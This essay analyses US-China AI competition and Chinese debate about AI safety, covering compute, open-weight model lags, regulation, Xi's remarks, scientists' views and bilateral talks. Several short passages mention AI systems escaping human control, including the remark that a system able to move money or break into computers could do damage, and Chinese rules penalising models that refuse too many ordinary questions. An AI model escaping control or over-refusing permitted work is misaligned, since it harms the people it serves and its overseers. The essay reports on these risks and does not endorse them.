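It is too early to judge the accuracy of the forecasts, which cover periods ending between 2029 and 2031. The speakers' claims about the present are easier to check.

Lin's lower figure for compute is fairly accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A hundred to one looks much too high for the two countries, though Lin could have meant his own lab by "ours". A count by location also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

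Lin's point about delivery got some support in July, though from Moonshot AI rather than Alibaba. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

Tang's claim that the gap might be widening is harder to judge. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable way to compare China with America because the best open-weight models have recently been Chinese and the best closed ones American, but it would miss a Chinese company that kept its strongest model closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score and the day that model's weights became public.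 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends somewhat on the starting date. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that day, it was only 52 days behind.

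Other measures give a different picture:

| Measure | How far open-weight models were behind |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| A LessWrong analysis, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

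The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from Tang's company, known abroad as Z.ai. The LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger gap on private tests may be closer to what users would notice. Yao made a similar point in January, when he complained that China gives too much weight to leaderboards. In November his team said it would not deliberately chase high rankings when training its next model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

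Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag on its general index at three months and has found a four-month lag since January 2026, which is a slight widening at most. Raschka's figures for Chinese models at release show the lag shrinking, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Tang's worry was reasonable in January, but the models released since then don't show the gap growing much.

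They can't rule it out either, because Tang was also talking about research. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The releases are three months apart, but the Chinese lab finished seven months later. Raschka himself notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even the seven-month gap wouldn't show who invented the methods. A lab that copies well could stay three months behind for years without making the kind of discovery Yao thought China needed.

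Staying close behind American labs may also be worth less than it seems. On ChinaTalk's podcast in July, Schneider argued that a lab that gives its model away, and has too little compute to serve many customers, will struggle to earn what Anthropic earns, however good the model is. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-run contest as more about economics than ability. Zhang said that if American models pulled further ahead without doing much for the American economy or American weapons, China might decide it had time to find another way. She thought Beijing would be more likely to let its labs rush ahead if the lead brought the United States real economic or strategic gains.

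## How AI safety and risk appear in Chinese debate

Whether Beijing lets its labs rush ahead will depend partly on how dangerous Chinese officials and researchers think AI is. Zhang has published little about this. Her confirmed work is mainly about chips and competition. ChinaTalk lists two pieces from November 2025 under her name, *The WeChat AI Field Guide* and *The Z.ai Playbook* (with Schneider and Lily Ottinger), but neither appears to be mainly about safety.

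People other than Zhang wrote most of ChinaTalk's signed work on the subject. In November 2024 the newsletter ran an article in which Ottinger asked where China's AI safety institute was, and another by Nicholas Welch on the state registry of algorithms. The two most relevant pieces, on China's AI safety business and on Anthropic's quarrel with the US Department of War, came out in early 2026, and neither is known to be Zhang's.

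### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and readers often have to infer which from the subject. In the argument over the H200 chip, it referred both to chips without hidden backdoors and to a supply that Washington couldn't cut off. When the internet regulator reviews a chatbot's *anquan*, it mostly checks what the chatbot says about politics. A researcher may use the same word for keeping an AI system under human control. Gao Wen, who briefed China's leaders on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper whose English title refers to the "security risks" of AGI, where most English-speaking researchers would write "safety".

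BotSmart, a Chinese company that helps AI developers comply with regulations, provides another example. In a passage that ChinaTalk quotes in English, BotSmart forecasts the growth of the "AI safety" market and, two sentences later, calls "AI security" an unavoidable requirement. Both terms probably translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*. Much of the demand in this market comes from companies that need a chatbot approved, though a reader of the English might imagine a large industry working to prevent AI disasters.

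According to ChinaTalk's article, a company seeking approval submits a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories of risk. It also tests the model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and the model must not refuse too many ordinary ones. The writer, posing as a student start-up from Peking University, asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for help and got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One seller offered to write the documents in 15 working days, with a full refund if the regulator rejected them, but left improving the model to the customer.

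Some firms offer more than paperwork. RealAI tests models against deliberate attacks and researches loss of control, though it wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had. BotSmart sells tests of "ideological alignment". It expects the market to grow from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028. It gives the annual growth rate as 22.3%, but those figures imply about 28%.

ChinaTalk doubted the forecast, partly because regulators had shown little interest in biological weapons or in models that pursue the wrong goals. That objection was fair early in 2026 but is weaker now. By September, the regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI.

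### What Xi told the Politburo

The clearest official statement in ChinaTalk's coverage came from a study session on 25 April 2025, when a professor lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. In closing remarks, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in core technologies, which include advanced chips. He also described AI's risks as "unprecedented" and wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

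The anonymous author who analysed the readout for ChinaTalk thought Xi had gone further on safety than in 2018, and possibly further than ever before. Xi's language resembled that of a document from the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's new representative in international safety discussions. The association had proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The choice of lecturer also suggested some concern. Party staff can spend months preparing these sessions, and both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI, Gao and now Zheng Nanning, had spoken publicly about its dangers.

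The same author cautioned that the study session did not necessarily mean a change of policy, because such sessions usually publicise views the leader already holds. The author added that the Party had promised a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024 but had made little visible progress, and thought the association was mostly a "talk shop" for dealing with foreigners. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, were more hopeful. They called the association's emergence a pivotal moment but warned that it faced substantial challenges at home.

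English readers can easily misread Xi's statement in the readout that AI could be an "international public good". Xinhua translated "international" as "global". Chinese safety researchers, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, had argued that AI *safety* was a global public good because every country gains when any country reduces the danger. Xi was talking about sharing the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries, which the ChinaTalk author suspected meant good terms for countries that work with China. Anyone who quotes the phrase as support for shared safety work is probably attributing Xue's idea to Xi.

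Officials have since become more specific. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of a government-backed framework for managing AI risk. The first barely touched on the dangers that worry Western safety researchers, while the second gave more space to misuse, loss of control and job losses. People involved told Sheehan the change meant that these issues were now on the agenda, but that officials hadn't decided what they thought about them. A third version followed in September 2026.

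### Scientists and founders

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy begins with Xi, and that prominent scientists can influence how officials understand a problem. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua computer scientist, gave the closing talk at AGI-Next in January 2026. He said people want AI to take on harder and harder tasks but fear it will become a "subject" in its own right, as only humans have been until now.

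Zhang Bo divided these subjects into three levels. At the first, a machine can act usefully on its own. He thought this had already happened and welcomed it. At the second, a machine could bear responsibility for its actions, which he hoped for but considered technically very difficult. At the third, a machine would be conscious and have experiences of its own, which he thought people feared most. He told company leaders that they might not need to think that far ahead.

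This puts the main danger in an odd place, because a machine could escape human control at the first level. A system that can move money or break into computers doesn't need consciousness to do damage. Chinese scientists also disagree about whether machine consciousness is something to fear. At the same conference, Tang Jie of Zhipu listed self-awareness among the abilities future models should have and said he was "somewhat supportive" of trying to build it. Zheng, the professor who lectured the Politburo, has described giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's three great challenges.

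Zhang Bo also questioned whether machines should align with humans at all. He said humans are greedy and deceptive, while machines originally were neither, so humans are clearly not the highest standard. This is a reasonable objection to copying human character, but Western researchers usually use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. By that definition, a greedy, deceptive model would be misaligned no matter how human it seemed.

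He thought the most important task was governing the people who build and use AI. This approach addresses misuse and careless development, and it fits a regulatory system that holds companies responsible for what their models do. It helps less if a model acts against the wishes of both its developers and its users.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, was more worried about stopping AGI research. According to ChinaTalk, which printed only a summary of his talk, he argued that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. He was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model, which is itself a product of AGI research.

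Someone could also accept the argument that humanity should never abandon AGI and still want tests before each release, or a slower pace. Moonshot itself accepts some limits. AI Safety in China reported that by October the company had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. It also covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

### How the worries compare with Western ones

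American and Chinese officials no longer fit the usual assumption that Americans worry about losing control of AI and Chinese officials don't. Jordan Schneider said on the May podcast that talk of existential risk had spread much less in China than in Berkeley, where many American safety researchers work. But Vice President JD Vance and other American officials had openly mocked AI safety, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's insistence on human control.

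Sheehan thought Chinese labs' testing for the most serious risks was far below the level of American labs'. He thought this was because Chinese companies already spend so much effort on compulsory checks that they add few voluntary ones, while American companies have faced little regulation and put more into their own tests. Concordia AI, which monitors leading models, found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

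American safety researchers often warn that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. On the podcast, Sheehan said Chinese experts had been more sceptical, and tentatively suggested this was because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, called this "a bad take" because the Communist Party plans obsessively for the worst case. Schneider added that people in China can't discuss terrorism freely on WeChat. If he is right, we can't infer much about how many people worry about AI and terrorism from how few posts mention it.

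The two systems differ most on content, since no American regulator requires chatbots to avoid political subjects. Sheehan thinks Chinese technology policy tends to move through three stages: controlling information, spreading the technology through the economy, and then dealing with its social effects. He said AI was just entering the third. In April 2026 China finalised rules on human-like AI companions that address addiction, harm to minors and psychosis. Gewirtz said deepfakes and the effects on children had also worried the American public more than weapons had, so ordinary concerns in the two countries may differ less than their censorship rules do.

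Jobs have also become a higher priority for Chinese officials. As Sheehan recalled it, the 2025 framework warned that AI would reduce the value of labour relative to capital and disrupt society. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was less worried at AGI-Next, saying that people who know how to use AI were replacing people who don't, and that the remedy was education. Schneider noted that American funders who focus on existential risk tend to give unemployment less attention because it doesn't threaten human survival.

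### Anthropic and the race

Chinese commentators are most suspicious of Western safety arguments when those arguments support restrictions on China. Anthropic has done much to promote both the arguments and the restrictions, and events in February 2026 made it an unusually good target for their criticism. On the 23rd, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove its limits on military use of its Claude models, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The same day, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. Trump then barred the company from federal contracts, and Hegseth threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, as Washington had done with Huawei.

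Much of the reaction that ChinaTalk translated was mockery. Writers called Anthropic's distillation complaint a case of "the thief crying thief", because the company had trained its own models on other people's writing. The technology outlet 36Kr thought Anthropic was invoking China to win its argument with the Pentagon. A column at Guancha, the nationalistic news site, called Anthropic's statement that it could trace queries to individual researchers the best possible advertisement for open models. ChinaTalk replied that companies offering open models online can monitor their customers too. The column's point holds only for users who run a model on their own machines.

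Xinzhi Observatory, another Guancha column, treated Anthropic much more fairly than its H200 coverage might suggest. It argued that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, criticised Chinese labs and also refused the American military because he feared powerful AI in anybody's hands. TMTPost, a business and technology outlet, concluded more bleakly that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics end up crushed by power.

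ChinaTalk reported that many Chinese observers thought their country had already settled whether companies can limit military use of AI, since Chinese companies never claimed that right. Questions about autonomous weapons are less settled. In a February 2025 essay in the *People's Daily*, the scholar Zhu Qichao asked who should answer for an AI weapon's mistakes. He described humans shifting from operating weapons systems to supervising them from outside. ChinaTalk took the essay's publication there as a sign that leaders wanted more debate, which is plausible but reveals little about what the Chinese army is building.

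The article also covers Taiwan, where the defence analyst Pei-Shiue Hsieh argued that China would gain an overwhelming advantage if American companies refused military work. Many Americans make the same argument against regulation in the US. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit, largely rebuts what its host calls the "but China" objection.

A mainland WeChat article translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* said Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's case for racing ahead "subtly shifts responsibility for AI safety risks onto China". In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper urging tougher measures to preserve the American lead. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a commentary in a state science newspaper, argued that the company should have called for cooperation.

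Many Chinese readers of Western AI safety essays may never see the arguments about US-China competition. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese sources presented four Western essays in which that competition is a central theme. Only 43% of the sources mentioned it. For Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" the figure was 18%, and one translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Chinese readers may find the warnings about AI more persuasive without the accusations against their government, but they also miss the authors' reasons for wanting to hold China back.

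### Concern, diplomacy or control

Some American analysts think Chinese safety talk is mostly tactical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety and recommended maximum pressure through export controls. Some evidence supports a tactical motive. According to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), a *People's Daily* commentary in June welcomed cooperation but attached conditions. The third version of the risk framework also appeared shortly before Xi met Trump in Washington, when looking responsible was useful.

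Diplomacy alone doesn't explain China's domestic work on AI safety. Chinese officials have set up a technical standards group under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who according to Sheehan takes AI safety seriously. Such standards earn little praise abroad and impose costs on Chinese companies. Gewirtz recalled that Beijing gave the Biden administration a "cold shoulder" when it first proposed talks on AI safety, which would be strange if Beijing mainly wanted to use the subject for diplomacy.

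Information control explains most of what regulators have enforced so far. The concern about loss of control is probably real among scientists and at least some officials, but it has changed documents more than what companies must do. A better test would be whether the regulator ever delays a popular model because it is dangerous, even though its political content is acceptable.

### Talks with the United States

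The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in May 2024 and then stopped for two years. Gewirtz thinks Washington's interest revived because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. AI Safety in China reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that both sides agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue after Trump visited Beijing that May.

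During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference in names doesn't mean that only Washington wanted to discuss machines far smarter than people.

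Sheehan had expected little from a hotline and wanted technical staff to compare how they test models, even though learning to test for a dangerous ability can help a lab develop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a similar plan on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to share methods for evaluating models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

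Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear what the guardrails are, or whether the formal dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). "Involved" could cover a person who approves every strike, or one who only watches from outside, as in the arrangement Zhu Qichao described.
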